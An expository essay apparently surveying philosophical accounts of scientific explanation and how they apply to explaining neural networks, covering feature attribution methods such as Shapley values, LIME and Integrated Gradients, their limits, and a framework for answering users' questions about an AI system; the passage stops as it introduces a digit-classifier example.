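# Scientifically inspired explanations of AI models and the standards science offers for them

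## How science explains, and what there is to explain about an AI model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why trained systems behave as they do, such as why one program classified a mammogram as dense tissue or why another turned down a loan applicant. Most of its tools perform feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, such as an income, a word or a pixel, for its contribution to one output. Philosophers of science were studying explanation long before XAI existed. In recent years some of them, along with some computer scientists, have argued that explanations of a trained system, or *model*, should meet the standards that scientists apply to explanations of cells, storms and planets.

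It is not entirely clear which standards science offers for explanations, because philosophers have never agreed on a single theory of scientific explanation, as Räz (2024) points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. They have produced rival accounts, most of which have a well-known counterexample. These counterexamples matter for AI at least as much as the accounts do.

### Deduction, relevance, unification

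The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, dates the modern study of scientific explanation to 1948, when Hempel and Oppenheim published *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They divided an explanation into the *explanandum*, a description of what needs explaining, and the *explanans*, the statements that explain it. The explanandum may describe a single event or a general regularity. For an AI model, it might describe one output or a pattern across thousands of outputs.

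The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* lists Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation. The statements that explain (the explanans) must be true, and what they explain (the explanandum) must follow from them logically. At least one of the statements must be a law of nature without which the deduction would fail. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". On this view, explaining an event means showing that anyone who knew the circumstances and the laws should have expected it.

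A flagpole 10 metres high casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow equals the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle. The height, the angle and the law about light entail the length of the shadow, and they seem to explain it. But one can also deduce the height of the pole from the shadow, the angle and the law. This deduction meets every condition on the list, although nobody believes that the pole is 10 metres high *because of* its shadow. The conditions also allow irrelevant premises. If all table salt that a witch has touched with her wand dissolves in water, and a witch has touched this sample, it follows that the sample will dissolve, even though the witch's touch has nothing to do with why it dissolves. Wesley Salmon, the philosopher who pressed this kind of case hardest,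 remarked that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

In his own 1971 proposal, Salmon dropped the requirement that an explanation be an argument. He defined a property C as statistically relevant to an outcome B, within a population A, when P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Hexing salt with a wand is not statistically relevant to whether it dissolves, because hexed and unhexed salt dissolve equally often. To explain why a patient with a streptococcal infection recovered quickly, Salmon would divide all such patients into groups by every property statistically relevant to quick recovery. Suppose the only relevant properties are whether the patient took penicillin and whether the strain resists it. Patients who took the drug and had a non-resistant strain then form one group, and everybody else forms the other, since penicillin makes no difference against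 a resistant strain. The explanation consists of the overall probability of quick recovery, the probability within each group, and the group to which this patient belongs.

The probability does not have to be high. If only 20 per cent of the treated patients with a non-resistant strain recover quickly, the same information still explains why one of them did. It also explains why the next patient did not. Salmon agreed that it does, but many people find this hard to accept.

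The standard objection to Salmon's account is that different causal arrangements can produce identical statistics, so a complete list of statistical relevance relations may not settle what causes what. For example, falling air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so low readings and storms tend to occur together. Salmon's account correctly recognizes that once the pressure is known, the reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. But the probabilities would follow the same pattern if the barometer changed the pressure and the pressure then caused the storm.

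Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, tried to avoid the difficulties of deduction in another way. On his account, scientists explain by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from a few argument patterns, which are templates with blanks and instructions for filling them in. The fewer and stricter the patterns, and the more conclusions they yield, the better the explanations. For example, the flagpole is as tall as it is because somebody cut it to that length and nothing has shortened it since. The same template, which traces a thing's dimensions to its origin and later changes, works for mountains, stars and organisms. A template that derives dimensions from shadows would add one more pattern and no new conclusions. If it replaced the template about origins, scientists could no longer derive the dimensions of objects that cast no usable shadow. Kitcher's account therefore excludes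 the shadow template, so shadows do not explain heights.

This makes the verdict depend on the accident that some things cast no shadow. Barnes (1992) argued that unification cannot account for the direction of explanation at all. With Newton's laws, an astronomer can calculate next year's planetary positions from today's, and today's from next year's. The two sets of derivations are equally numerous and have the same form, but only the calculation that runs forward in time seems to explain anything. Economy of derivation also seems too easy to achieve. From the fact that an animal is a mammal, one can infer that it has a backbone and a heart, and the same inference works for thousands of species, yet biologists still regard the classification as description.

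A natural diagnosis is that all these accounts leave out causes, or try to derive them from logic, statistics or economy alone. On causal accounts, we explain an event by citing what caused it. On mechanistic accounts, we explain a phenomenon by showing how parts and their activities are organised to produce it. On pragmatic accounts, an explanation answers someone's question, and how good the answer is depends on what that person knows, wants and has in mind as the alternative.

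### What a network consists of

Most of the models that people want explained are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from small units, called nodes, arranged in layers. Each node multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the node's *activation*. For example, if a node receives the numbers 4 and 1, its weights are 0.5 and −1, and its constant is zero, the sum is 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 1. If its fixed function keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, the activation is also 1. Training adjusts the weights step by step to shrink the gap between the network's outputs and the correct answers in a dataset. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

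An engineer with access to a network can, in one sense, know everything about it. She can read any weight and repeat any calculation exactly, and she can overwrite any activation to see what happens. Few biologists have comparable access to what they study. Yet Buijsman (2023) argues in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that networks remain hard to understand because they have up to a trillion parameters, which makes for far too many calculations for anyone to follow, and because those calculations have no easily understandable meaning.

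The lack of meaning is a deeper problem than size, because it would remain in a network small enough to print on a page. When an astronomer derives the future position of Mars, each number stands for something, such as a mass, a velocity or a distance, but the weight of 0.5 in the small node above stands for nothing in particular. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) quotes earlier work by Boge that describes weights and activations as "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content". That is a fair description of the numbers as training leaves them, but whether researchers can later find out what some of them represent is an empirical question.

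Anyone who explains a network therefore has to leave things out. Schuster and Boge cite a formulation by Søgaard in which the best description minimises a weighted sum of its size and its discrepancy from the original model. A complete copy of the network has no discrepancy but is enormous. The right weights depend on the purpose of the explanation. A researcher looking for a fault will accept a longer description than a user who only wants to know whether to rely on one prediction.

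### Do the weights explain the output?

A bolder reply is that the complete copy is already an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) defend this view in *What is Interpretability?* and apply it to an 18-layer network that doctors at a Massachusetts hospital used to assess breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers drew on 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. In testing, its classifications matched those of expert radiologists in 77 per cent of cases with four density categories, and in 87 per cent with only two, dense and non-dense. In clinical use, agreement rose to 90 and 94 per cent respectively.

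Suppose the network classifies an image as dense. Erasmus and colleagues would explain this in Hempel's manner, by deducing the classification from the numbers that encode the image, every weight, the way the nodes connect, and the rule that the system outputs the most probable class. Their premises also include the output value, which should be dropped because a premise that already states the result makes the deduction trivial. The derivation is immensely long, but it is still a deduction. They generalise this point into what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. Added complexity does reduce understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation. In their view, people who complain that accurate networks are unexplainable are really complaining that the available explanations are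 hard to understand.

This proposal rightly separates whether an explanation is correct from whether anybody can use it, since explanations in XAI very often have one of these properties without the other. But Schuster and Boge object to the claim that the weights explain by deduction, because they doubt that a network instantiates a law. They add that the proposal is unconnected to what XAI researchers do.

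The generalisation "this network, given input x, returns output y" falls awkwardly between a law and an accidental truth. Hempel's example of a law is that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure. His example of an accident is that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, if true. The generalisation about the network concerns a single artefact, and another hour of training would make it false. But we can infer from it what the network *would* return for images nobody has shown it, whereas we can infer nothing from the baldness of the 1964 board about a person who might have joined. The rule that the system outputs the most probable class looks even less like a law of nature, since engineers chose it and could have chosen otherwise.

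This would be easier to settle if philosophers had a definition of a law. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, counts the lack of one among the most "vexing" problems that the deductive account raises. Erasmus and colleagues could also concede that generalisations about a network are not laws, but maintain that they explain. Biologists and economists explain things with generalisations that have exceptions or a very narrow scope, and some philosophers conclude that such generalisations explain without being laws. The same could hold for a network. The explanation would then no longer be deductive-nomological, and one would need some other reason to think that it explains.

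The flagpole seems to be a more serious problem for the proposal than the missing law. In the earlier example of a node with inputs 4 and 1, one can deduce that the first weight is 0.5 from the node's activation of 1, its inputs and its second weight. This is as valid as deducing the activation from the inputs and weights, but it doesn't explain why the weight is 0.5, which depends on how training went. So a deduction from the numbers in a network can fail to explain, just as deducing a flagpole's height from its shadow can, and we need a criterion other than deduction to identify the cases that do explain.

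A full list of a network's weights can also include irrelevant information when it is used to explain a single output. If a node's activation is zero, the weights that multiply it could take any value without changing the result. The list doesn't distinguish these weights from the ones that made a difference, and a radiologist who asked why the network called an image dense would want that distinction. Erasmus and colleagues concede that a useless premise can make an explanation markedly worse, though they deny that it destroys one. They see no danger that a network's complexity is irrelevant in the way that hexing is, but they dismiss this possibility too quickly for single outputs.

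Deduction once served quite well as a form of explanation in AI. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, describe MYCIN, an early program that applied rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs and could show them the reasoning behind its advice. People had written those rules in medical terms, so a physician could agree or disagree with a derivation from them. A derivation from a model's weights has the same logical form, but it doesn't give her anything she can agree or disagree with. Mattioli and colleagues think XAI later drifted from deduction towards statistics, as the philosophy of science did after Hempel.

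### Explaining the model and explaining the world

So far the explanandum has been something about the model, but scientists who use AI often want to explain something in the world, such as proteins or particles. The word "explanation" is used for both. To distinguish them, Räz splits machine learning into five parts: a system in the world (S), the data that researchers sample from it (D), the function from inputs to outputs (F), the model that computes this function (M) and the optimisation procedure that trains the model (O). One can then classify an explanation by which parts its explanandum and explanans belong to. It explains the model if the explanandum is F, M or O, and it uses the model to explain the world if the explanandum is D or S and the explanans includes F, M or O.

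The scheme shows why a model's inner workings can matter to a rejected applicant even if, as people sometimes claim, she has no interest in them. She may not want M itself explained, but the best explanation of the output she received may still have to draw on M. A tool with access only to inputs and outputs could not supply that explanation.

AlphaFold2 shows how far the two kinds of explanation can diverge. This network, developed by DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, a problem scientists had failed to solve for half a century. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, doubt that it has explained much. They quote the science writer Philip Ball, who observed in 2020 that the program finds correlations between sequence and structure in about 170,000 known cases but does not reveal the mechanism by which a protein folds.

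According to Boge and Mosig, the philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that *link uncertainty*, rather than the network's opacity, limits how well we can understand a phenomenon through a model. Link uncertainty concerns how much evidence connects the model to the phenomenon and how good that evidence is. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation in cities. The model's inputs and outputs need to match evidence about how people choose where to live, but how a programmer implements it hardly matters.

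Räz and Beisbart accept this only for a weak notion of understanding. A biologist who works with AlphaFold2's predictions may come to understand protein structure better, in the sense of being more familiar with the subject. Understanding *why* proteins fold as they do requires an explanation, and Räz and Beisbart argue that to get one, researchers must know which properties of the data the network responds to and how it combines them. AlphaFold2 looks like a hard case for Sullivan, since there is abundant evidence linking it to real proteins but still no explanation of why they fold as they do. Schelling's model may be a poor guide here, because it is simple enough that anyone can see what drives its results, so opacity isn't an issue.

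Boge and Mosig take a middle position. They agree that researchers need to know which properties of the data a network has picked up on, but deny that researchers need to know how the network works inside. Their evidence comes from particle physics, where networks learned to separate signals from background. One group of physicists added quantities derived from physical laws to the training data, and performance hardly improved. Another group used statistical methods to remove the corresponding information from the data, and performance collapsed. The network had evidently been extracting that information unaided, and the physicists established this without examining its inner workings. The experiments support the distinction between *what* a network has learned and *how* it computes. However, they worked because the physicists already had good candidates for what the information might be,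 and for protein folding nobody could write down such candidates in advance.

The dispute matters little to a rejected loan applicant or a regulator, who want to know about the model itself. Strong evidence that a lender's model predicts defaults accurately concerns how the model relates to the world, and does not explain why the applicant was rejected.

If a model performs well, people may not need such explanations. Alex London, whose argument Buijsman discusses, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and still do not know why lithium steadies mood. Clinical trials justified these treatments, and tested performance could justify an algorithm in the same way. Buijsman answers that a diagnostic model, unlike a drug, makes or supports decisions, and doctors can normally give reasons for their decisions even when they cannot explain a drug's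 chemistry.

Boge and Mosig describe a case that suggests a further reply. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure scurvy, and from 1797 the British navy gave its sailors a daily ration. For more than a hundred years the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. The navy had boiled the juice, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C in 1933, and cheap synthetic vitamin C followed. Lind's trial was sound, but the navy could not learn from it which changes in circumstances would spoil the cure. People who deploy a model in a new hospital or country are in much the same position. Boge and Mosig conclude that where the stakes are high, explanations of AI should satisfy the same conditions as explanations in science, and above all be testable. Kästner and Crook (2024),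 in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, likewise argue that safety requires an understanding of how a trained system works as a whole, which piecemeal methods do not provide.

These arguments concern what explanations ought to achieve. Evidence is still needed on whether an explanation is true of the model and whether it helps the person who receives it, who may be a user acting on an output or an auditor checking the model for faults. The derivation from every weight is true but helps almost nobody, and a short, plausible story could easily be helpful but false. Are scientific forms of explanation truer of the model, or more helpful to users and auditors, than scores for input features?

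## What feature attribution computes and what it leaves out

Most feature attribution methods compare a model's output for one input with its output for a reference input, called the *baseline*. Suppose a lender's model gives one applicant a 60 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and gives 75 per cent to a baseline applicant with average income, savings and years in work. An attribution method divides the difference of −15 percentage points among the three features. It might assign −12 to income, −5 to savings and +2 to years in work. The baseline here is an average, but it can also be a row of zeros, a black or blurred image, or a set of past cases whose outputs the method averages.

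### Shapley values

The most studied way of dividing the gap comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing out what a group of players earns together, and XAI researchers apply it by treating input features as the players. Switching the input features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time can change the output at each step. The Shapley value of an input feature is the average change from its own switch, taken over every possible order of switching.

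In symbols, let d be the number of input features, and let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

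Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, and a player who never changes anything gets nothing. The fourth condition is that a player's share in the sum of two games equals the sum of her shares in each. The proof leaves the choice of v open, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods.

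Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the input features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets, although a fast algorithm can calculate them exactly for models built from decision trees.

### Two networks with the same scores

Two tiny networks can compute the majority value of three inputs, a, b and c, in different ways. Each input is 0 or 1, and both networks output 1 if at least two inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Network A computes the sum t = a + b and outputs 1 if t + c is at least 2. Network B computes the products ab, ac and bc and outputs 1 if any of them is 1.

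With an all-zero baseline and the input (1,1,0), the output stays at 0 until both a and b have their actual values, so whichever is set later gets credit for the whole change from 0 to 1. Each is set after the other in three of the six possible orders, so each scores 1/2, and c scores 0. For the input (1,1,1), the output changes when the second input is set to its actual value. Each input is second in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3.

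| Input (a, b, c) | Output | Shapley values | Output if b alone changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The scores correctly divide the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but they don't measure how the output would change if one input changed from its current value. For the input (1,1,1), b has a positive score, but changing b makes no difference to the output. For (1,0,0), b scores zero, but changing b flips the output.

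The scores are also identical for networks A and B, because the formula uses only outputs. Many researchers regard this as a merit. Sundararajan and colleagues made it a requirement, which they called *implementation invariance*: two networks that return the same output for every input should get the same scores. Their reason, according to *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, was that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features. This seems right for a rejected applicant, who should not receive different scores because an engineer has rewritten the program without changing any of its decisions. But somebody who wants to know how the network arrived at its output would need to know about t in one case and the three products in the other. Nobody can recover these from the scores, and telling the networks apart would require changing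 something inside them.

Some methods do use a network's internal layers, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards, one layer at a time, to the input features. Sarpong and Commey say it is implementation-invariant only under certain conditions, so its scores may depend on how a network is built. But it still assigns scores only to a, b and c, not to t or ab.

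### LIME and gradients

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", gets its scores by fitting a simple model to the complicated one around a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by blacking out patches of an image or deleting words, and runs the complicated model on each copy. Copies that resemble the original get more weight. LIME then fits the simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, by minimising the weighted squared difference between the two models' outputs plus a penalty for complexity. The fitted model's coefficients are the scores.

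For the majority networks and the input (1,1,1), setting none, some or all of the inputs to zero gives eight copies. If all eight count equally and there is no penalty for complexity, the best linear fit is −1/4 + (a + b + c)/2. Each input therefore scores 1/2, compared with a Shapley value of 1/3. The fitted model returns 1.25 for (1,1,1), where the networks return 1. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, found weights for the copies that make this kind of fit return exactly the Shapley values, so the difference between 1/2 and 1/3 comes entirely from how much each copy counts.

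Gradient methods measure how fast a model's output changes as each input feature changes very slightly. A single backward pass through a network gives this rate, called the gradient, for every input feature, so these methods take little compute. On images, they produce a heatmap of pixels called a *saliency map*.

A slope can be misleading where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 has lifted the output from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a saliency map would show x as almost irrelevant. A method called *Integrated Gradients* avoids this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplying the average by the distance travelled:

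IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x)

In the example this gives 0.993, the full difference. But the scores depend on the baseline again. If a model multiplies its two inputs, and both are 1, Integrated Gradients gives each of them 1/2 with the baseline (0,0). With the baseline (1,0), it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, since each compares the input with a different baseline. This dependence does more harm when the baseline is arbitrary. With a black image as the baseline, for example, every black pixel scores zero, even if the model recognises tyres by their blackness.

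### The choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace most differences between current attribution methods to five choices. These are what it means for an input feature to be absent (for Shapley values), which reference input to use, which path to average slopes along, which altered copies of the input to run the model on, and which quantity to preserve when passing scores back through a network. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that users rarely see them.

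The meaning of absence matters most when input features are correlated. Suppose an applicant is 22 years old. The marginal version of SHAP fills in her missing features with values from other people, so it may run the model on a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data contains no such person, so the model's output for her may be arbitrary. The conditional version fills in only values that are plausible for a 22-year-old. But if the model uses work experience and ignores age, age can still get a large score because it helps predict work experience. The marginal version seems preferable for explaining the model, since it gives a score of zero to any feature the model ignores, but it relies on outputs for people who could not exist.

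A score can also be correct about the model but misleading about the world. Suppose a clinic weighs its patients in their clothes, records the weight of the clothes, and trains a model that estimates body weight by subtracting the clothing weight from the total. Clothing weight may have no statistical association with body weight, but it gets a substantial negative score because the model uses it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports proofs that Shapley values, SHAP, LIME, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients all give importance to suppressors, and treats this as a defect. It is a defect if a doctor uses the scores to find out which measurements are related to a disease, but the score is correct for an engineer who wants to know what the model depends on.

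Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that any study using attribution should report. The items include the exact output being explained, what counts as one input feature, the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the number of samples and the failures the method is prone to. Reporting them would make scores easier to reproduce and harder to over-interpret, but would not settle which baseline to choose. For large language models, they regard attribution as largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers, and it is unclear whether scores should go to word fragments, words, passages or documents.

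### What nobody can infer from the scores

People often use scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The majority networks show that this inference can fail, since b scores zero for the input (1,0,0) even though changing b would change the output. The paper proves that the inference fails much more generally.

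Their main theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the scores for an input add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties.

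The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the input features vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, whatever behaviour the user is asking about, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way inside the neighbourhood and follow almost any simple pattern of straight lines outside it. Reasonably large neural networks satisfy this second assumption.

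Suppose a user has only the scores and wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls with income near a particular applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any rule she uses, the probability of correctly identifying a rising model, in the worst case over all rising models, and the corresponding probability for falling models add up to at most 1. A coin toss achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

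Two models with income as their only input feature show why. Both predict a 0.4 chance of repayment at the baseline, an income of zero, and a 0.6 chance for an applicant who earns 50,000. Completeness then requires the score for income to be 0.2 in both models. But the first model's prediction might rise steadily with income, while the second's rises to 0.8 at an income of 30,000 and is falling at 50,000. A pay rise would then increase the applicant's predicted chance of repayment under the first model and reduce it under the second. The general proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it further away, which can give income any score.

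This result concerns the worst case, and training might seldom produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 test cases from each dataset, they moved single input features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range. They checked whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tables, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, though this may be partly because they treated each pixel as a separate input feature, and single pixels rarely matter much.

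Attribution scores can be correct even where the theorem applies. In the income example, 0.2 is the correct difference from the baseline for both models. The theorem doesn't apply to every method or every model. All the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and plain gradients, which are not complete, reliably show what a sufficiently small change will do. The proof also assumes continuous inputs, so it does not directly cover the majority networks, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values. Two methods could agree perfectly and both be useless for predicting the effect of a change, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to conclude from the theorem that disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable.

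Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach of deciding what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. Suppose a hospital's watermark might appear in ten particular pixels, and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would then have a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting whether a 5 per cent change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. This is slow but comes with a guarantee. SHAP and Integrated Gradients fall short here because they compress the model's outputs into a few numbers that suit a different question. Treating the model as a closed box isn't the problem, since repeated runs also need no access to its internals.

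### Do the scores explain anything?

Some philosophers deny that attribution scores are explanations. Boge and Mosig find in Páez, Krishnan and Buijsman the argument that explanations consist of claims and that the outputs of XAI methods are nothing like claims. The numbers 1/2, 1/2 and 0 are neither true nor false until somebody states what they measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly distinguish a simplified approximation of a model from an explanation of what the model did.

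If the complaint is only about form, it is easy to meet, because the scores can be stated as a claim that is true of both networks: "Compared with an all-zero input, a and b each account for half of the output." It is harder to show that this claim explains anything. If someone asks why the network returned 1 for (1,1,0), a good answer is that two of the inputs were 1 and that two are enough. The scores do not contain this rule. A reader must already know the rule to understand why a and b get a half each here but a third each when c is also 1.

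Fleisher has replied that attribution methods produce idealised models of a kind that science uses. Physicists, for example, use a model whose molecules take up no space to explain how real gases behave, and they don't reject it for being false. LIME's fitted model of the majority networks, −1/4 + (a + b + c)/2, is a fair test of this reply. It is false if taken literally, since it returns numbers such as 1.25 and −0.25, while the networks return only 0 or 1. But rounding its results to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives the right output for all eight combinations of inputs. Anyone who had the formula could work out that the inputs count equally and that any two are enough for an output of 1, but she could not work out how many are enough from the coefficients alone, which are what LIME reports as scores.

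So Fleisher's reply seems acceptable for the function that a network computes, at least when the user gets the whole fitted model. It is less convincing for how the network computes that function. Network A adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so the fitted model comes close to describing its steps. Network B multiplies pairs of inputs, so the same fitted model misdescribes its steps. LIME's procedure is identical in the two cases and does not show the user which network it is explaining.

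Boge and Mosig concede more to the critics. They claim only that attribution scores can help researchers build an explanation, given background knowledge and further work, not that the scores are typically explanations themselves. They imagine a scientist who runs LIME on many cases, notes which input features prompt each prediction, sees a pattern, and infers a real-world mechanism that would produce it. They add that any scientific model needs background knowledge before it can help anyone understand something, so attribution differs from the rest of science only in degree. Schuster and Boge take a similar view of SHAP, which can sometimes pick out possible causes for experiments to confirm.

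This is the more defensible reply, but it sets a low standard, because a lucky guess can also help someone build an explanation. Scores are useful in research only if they narrow the search better than guessing would. *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of attribution methods for electrocardiograms, describes how this narrowing works in practice. A heatmap may highlight the T-wave, the bump in the trace as the heart muscle recovers after a beat. The model might be responding to the wave's height, its shape, or the QT interval, which ends where the wave does. A cardiologist who knows these possibilities could change each one in the trace and rerun the model. But if the heatmap has highlighted the wrong part of the trace, none of these tests will find what the model responded to.

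## Answering users' questions with the structure of scientific explanation

Attribution methods start from a calculation and leave people to work out what the result explains. Tuckey, Russo and Broda (2020), in *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI*, set out to start from the questions people ask and write software to answer them. They wanted someone who knows nothing about an AI system to be able to question it the way a pupil questions a teacher. In their example, a student asks why a ball fell and is told that he dropped it and the earth attracted it. He then asks why the earth attracted it, and is told about the laws of gravity. Each reply explains one thing, and the conversation as a whole makes up the explanation.

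Software can hold such a conversation only if it has an organised set of answers. Tuckey and colleagues organised theirs with a scheme that Overton (2012) developed in *Explanation in Science* by studying how scientists explain things in print.

### Five categories and 25 forms

Most philosophers of explanation had argued from invented cases such as the flagpole. Overton instead collected all 781 research papers that the journal *Science* published in its regular issues over one year. He built his account on 25 sentences containing "explain", "explains" or "explained", then tested it on 100 sentences and 25 abstracts drawn at random. Only 32 of the papers contain "law", "laws" or "lawful", while 460 contain "mechanism" or "mechanisms". This is some evidence against Hempel's view that explanations need laws, although scientists can rely on a law without using the word.

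Overton concluded that anything that explains or needs explaining falls into one of five categories. One category is "models", his term for scientists' descriptions of how something works. We call these explanatory models below to distinguish them from trained AI systems.

| Category | Contents | Adding acid to water | A network that reads digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Measurements and observations | Readings on a pH meter | Records of the input, activations, weights and output |
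| Entities | Particular things | The ions and molecules in the beaker | This network, and each neuron and weight in it |
| Kinds | Classes of things | H₂O, H⁺, SO₄²⁻, H₂SO₄ | Neuron, weight, output |
| Explanatory models | Descriptions of how kinds behave | pH = −log[H⁺] | The equation for a neuron's activation |
| Theories | Principles behind explanatory models | Matter consists of atoms and molecules | Gradient descent, the principle behind most training |

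The chemistry example comes from Tuckey and colleagues. Students add sulphuric acid to water, and the pH reading falls from 7 to 5. One explanation is that the beaker now contains more H⁺ ions. This is an *entity-data* explanation, because it uses entities to explain data. Another is that pH = −log[H⁺], which is a *model-data* explanation. The students need both. From the formula, they can work out that a two-unit fall means a hundredfold rise in the concentration of ions, but not that anyone added ions. If they knew only that there were more ions, they would have no reason to expect the reading to fall rather than rise.

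What explains and what is explained can each fall into any of five categories, which makes 25 possible forms. Overton treats four of them as primary: a theory justifies an explanatory model, an explanatory model describes a kind, a kind has entities as its instances, and data measure an entity. Five more forms connect two items in the same category, as when one entity causes a change in another. The remaining 16 are combinations of these. For example, the formula for pH explains a meter's reading in three steps: the formula describes a kind of solution, the liquid in the beaker is an instance of that kind, and the meter measures that liquid. If a student has put the probe in the wrong beaker, the explanation fails even though the formula is true.

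According to Overton, all 25 count as explanations because they support answers to the question "what if things had been different?" For example, with fewer H⁺ ions, the reading would have been higher. He offers this as a minimum and explicitly leaves aside what makes one explanation better than another. By his estimate, about half of the sentences in the papers either explain something or infer something from what would best explain the evidence. A scheme that fits so much of what scientists write is useful for sorting answers but is unlikely to help much in choosing between them.

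### What the programmer writes and what the user can ask

Tuckey and colleagues apply the scheme to AI by treating a prediction as a physical event, like the fall of the ball. So when someone asks "Why is this a cat?" about a picture, the software explains why the system classified it as a cat, not why it is one. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) blames much of the confusion in XAI on a lack of clarity about what is being explained.

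A programmer first has to describe the AI system by hand. For each kind of entity, she writes a template that lists the properties of its instances. For example, a neuron (another word for a node) has a layer, a position in the layer, an activation and a name. She also defines the types of link that can hold between entities, and gives each type a reason in plain English and a number for its priority. Finally, she writes explanatory models, which record the kinds that take part in a process and which of their properties change. Each model also includes a "story" of how the change happens, which may be an equation, a graph or prose.

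At run time, when the AI system makes a prediction, the software fills in the templates. It creates an entity for every neuron and weight, copies in the values the system computed, and creates the individual links between the entities. The user sees the output and can ask two kinds of question.

A user can ask why an entity has a particular value. The software finds every link that explains this value and returns those it has not yet shown, starting with the highest priority. It shows lower-priority links only if she repeats the question. She can also ask about a link, such as why one neuron's activation affects another's. The software then looks for an explanatory model that involves both kinds of entity and changes the affected one, and shows her the model's story. Tuckey and colleagues separated the two types of question because research by Johnson and Johnson suggested that experts teach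 novices facts before procedures.

The user can then ask about anything an earlier answer mentioned. The same search works for any AI system a programmer has described in this format, and the description can include attribution. Tuckey and colleagues suggest adding layer-wise relevance propagation, so a user could start with a heatmap and ask how the method produced it.

These two kinds of question cover only four of the 29 explanations Overton identified in the sentences containing "explain". Three link an entity to an entity, and one links an explanatory model to an entity. The most common form, with nine cases, uses an explanatory model to explain a kind. Tuckey and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot yet ask about kinds. The software creates its entities for one prediction at a time, so a user could ask why the network read a particular 4 as a 9, but not why it often confuses 4s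 with 9s.

### A digit classifier and a logic program

Their first example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 input neurons, one for each pixel, followed by a hidden layer of 30 neurons and an output layer of 10, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit whose output neuron has the highest activation.

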